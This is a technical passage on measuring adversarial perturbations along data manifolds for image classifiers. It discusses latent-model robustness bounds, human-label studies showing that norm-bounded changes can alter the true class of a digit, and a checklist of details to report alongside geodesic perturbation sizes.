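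Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, analyse ordinary norm-bounded attacks on data that lie on a manifold. In their model, an image is x = φ(Wz), where z is a short latent code, W is a matrix and φ acts on each pixel value separately with a slope of at least c > 0. If σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of W, a pixel perturbation of L2 norm ε can shift the code recovered from the image by at most ε/(cσ). With c = 1, σ = 28 and ε = 1.5, the shift is at most 0.054. The codes of each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so few of them lie that close to the decision boundary.

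Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that if σ grows fast enough with the number of pixels, the most accurate classifier also becomes optimally robust. They also construct a classifier that stays vulnerable, so low-dimensional data make robustness possible but don't guarantee it. Their theorem limits the size of perturbations in pixel space, but an evaluator can also use the matrix W to convert a latent budget into pixel distances. If φ leaves its input unchanged, a latent step v has pixel length ‖Wv‖₂, so latent steps of the same length all have the same pixel length only if the singular values of W are all equal. For a nonlinear generator, the evaluator can compute the singular values of the generator's Jacobian at each image.

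Two attacks from 2026 use manifolds without measuring distance along them. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* passes each altered image through an operation such as resizing, denoising or a diffusion model before computing the gradient. This is meant to remove the parts of the perturbation that leave the manifold. The attack still uses a pixel norm to limit the perturbation's size, and the experiments measure transfer, how often images made to fool one network also fool others.

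In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) minimise the L2 distance between latent codes. Their attack uses only the classifier's predicted label. They report perturbation size and two measures of visual similarity. The "chords" in the title are the pixel differences between two generated images, not geodesics.

Their way of building the altered image is useful for measurement. A generator rarely reproduces a photograph exactly, so Khine and colleagues add the difference between two generated images to the original x:

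x′ = x + g(z′) − g(z)

where z is the code of the original and z′ is the altered code. This shifts the whole generated surface so that it passes exactly through x. Shifting a surface doesn't change pixel lengths along it, so the distance from g(z) to g(z′) is also the distance from x to x′ on the shifted surface. However, images on the shifted surface need not be natural, even if those on the original surface are.

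The table shows the quantity each method limits, minimises or measures.

| Work | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | Largest change to a latent number, 0.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | Largest change to a latent number, 0.02, and to a pixel value, 4/255 |
| Xiao and colleagues, generator | Size of the latent change |
| Xiao and colleagues, eigenvectors | L2 norm, equal to geodesic length because the space is flat |
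| Javanmard and Mehrabi | Pixel norm |
| *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories* | Pixel norm |
| Khine and colleagues | L2 distance between latent codes |
| Manitest and ManiFool | Geodesic length on a transformation manifold |

### When a short path changes the true label

Extending the lower stroke of a 5 until it closes a loop turns it into a 6, and the path along the manifold can be short. Sliding the same 5 across the frame takes a much longer path but doesn't change the label. So no single limit on geodesic distance can include every harmless change and exclude every change of class.

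Stutz and colleagues count an on-manifold image as adversarial only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Since that distribution is unknown, they rely on a separate generator for each class. When they instead trained one generator for all classes, they reduced the latent budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep the labels from changing. Some of the altered characters still changed class. Training on the altered characters slightly reduced ordinary accuracy because some of the labels were wrong.

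The difficulty applies to any distance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, we could label any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

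Geodesic distance is aligned if each class has its own separate, connected manifold, because then only distances between classes are infinite. But to build those manifolds exactly, we would need to know which images belong to each class, and that is the classification task. A learned class generator makes errors, so some of its images may belong to another class.

If the distance is not aligned with the true classes, a small perturbation budget excludes some changes that fool the classifier without changing the true class. A large budget includes images whose true class has changed, and a classifier that is robust across the whole budget must label them wrongly. Tramèr and colleagues call these images invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier's answer stays the same when the true class changes.

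### Tests with human labels

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often this happens on MNIST when pixel norms limit the size of the perturbation. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a change of class if at least 70 per cent of the labellers chose the same new label.

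| Alteration | Digits whose class changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, automatic | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automatic | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automatic | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

In the second row, the successful alterations changed 26 pixels on average. Changing 26 pixels has an L2 norm of at most 5.1, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. For comparison, sliding the white bar from the transformation examples sideways by one pixel has an L2 norm of 4.5 and does not change its shape.

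These results undermine some robustness guarantees. One network was proven to give the original label on at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63 per cent of the time. It agreed with the human labels on 12 per cent of the digits altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the norm ball contained digits of other classes. A certificate for a geodesic ball would be misleading for the same reason if the ball extended into another class.

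MNIST digits are simple, which makes their class easy for an attacker to change, but small perturbations can change the class of photographs too. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is invisible. They also cite Sharif and colleagues (2018), who reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10 with changes of 25/255 per pixel value, which amount to an L2 norm of at most 5.4 for images of that size.

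Learned perceptual distances measure how different two images look, not whether they share a label. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* limits the size of attacks using LPIPS, a distance between a network's internal activations for two images. It concludes that this limit closely approximates the set of changes that fool a classifier but that people can't see. A change that nobody can see preserves the label, but so do some visible changes, such as moving a digit across the frame. A limit based on visibility therefore excludes many of the changes that geodesic distance is meant to include.

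These human studies concern pixel norms and LPIPS, so their results can't validate a geodesic distance. An evaluator could test one in the same way by generating on-manifold perturbations of several geodesic lengths and asking people to label the results. The share of changed labels at each length would show how large a perturbation budget the manifold model can support. Comparing that share with the share for ordinary perturbations of the same L2 size would show whether geodesic distance predicts class changes better than L2 distance does.

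The test should use images that the attack found rather than random points at the same distance. An attack looks for images that the classifier labels differently from the original, and many of these may lie close to a real class boundary. The result also depends on the method. On MNIST at 0.4 per pixel, the automatic search changed the class of 37 per cent of digits, while the researcher changed the class of 88 per cent. The test also needs enough images, because even if none of 100 attacked images changes class, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

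### What to report with a geodesic size

A geodesic size is meaningful only with enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. A report should give:

- **The manifold model.** This includes its training data, its number of latent dimensions, and whether it covers one class or all of them.
- **The metric.** The evaluator should state any free parameters, such as a noise level, a density exponent or a penalty for leaving the manifold. If the attack limited latent coordinates, the report should say so and not call the limit a geodesic distance.
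- **The units.** Pixel lengths depend on the range of pixel values, the resolution and any blur. Distances under a density or feature metric also need a reference, such as the distance for a one-pixel shift.
- **The reconstruction error of the original image.** This is the L2 distance from the original to its reconstruction, together with the classifier's label for the reconstruction. Lin and colleagues' ordinary network was 74.7 per cent accurate on reconstructions but 67.2 per cent on the original photographs. If a classifier already mislabels the reconstruction, the search would report a perturbation of length zero even if the classifier labels the original correctly.
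- **The off-manifold remainder.** This is the distance from the perturbed image to its projection, with the same figure for clean test images as a baseline.
- **The solver checks.** These include the number of segments, the change in length when that number doubles, and the results from other starting paths. The report should also state for how many images the attack found no error.
- **The label check.** The evaluator should say who labelled the perturbed images, how many labellers had to agree, and what share of the images kept their original label.
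- **The L2 norm of the perturbation.** Under the pixel pullback, the report should also give the chord between the two reconstructions, because this is a lower bound on the geodesic distance.

An invented example for one handwritten digit combines these figures. The evaluator uses a ten-dimensional generator trained on a single class, the pixel pullback metric, and images of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The best path has length 2.05 with 50 segments and 2.06 with 100, and no other starting path gives a shorter one. The original is 2.4 from its reconstruction, which the classifier labels correctly. The evaluator adds the difference between the two generated endpoint images to the original, so the L2 norm of the perturbation equals the chord, 1.90. The perturbed image is 2.3 from the manifold, compared with a median of 2.5 for clean test images, and 38 of 40 people give it the original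 label. The classifier therefore made a real error, the true geodesic distance is between 1.90 and 2.06, and the generator's error on the original digit is larger than the perturbation.
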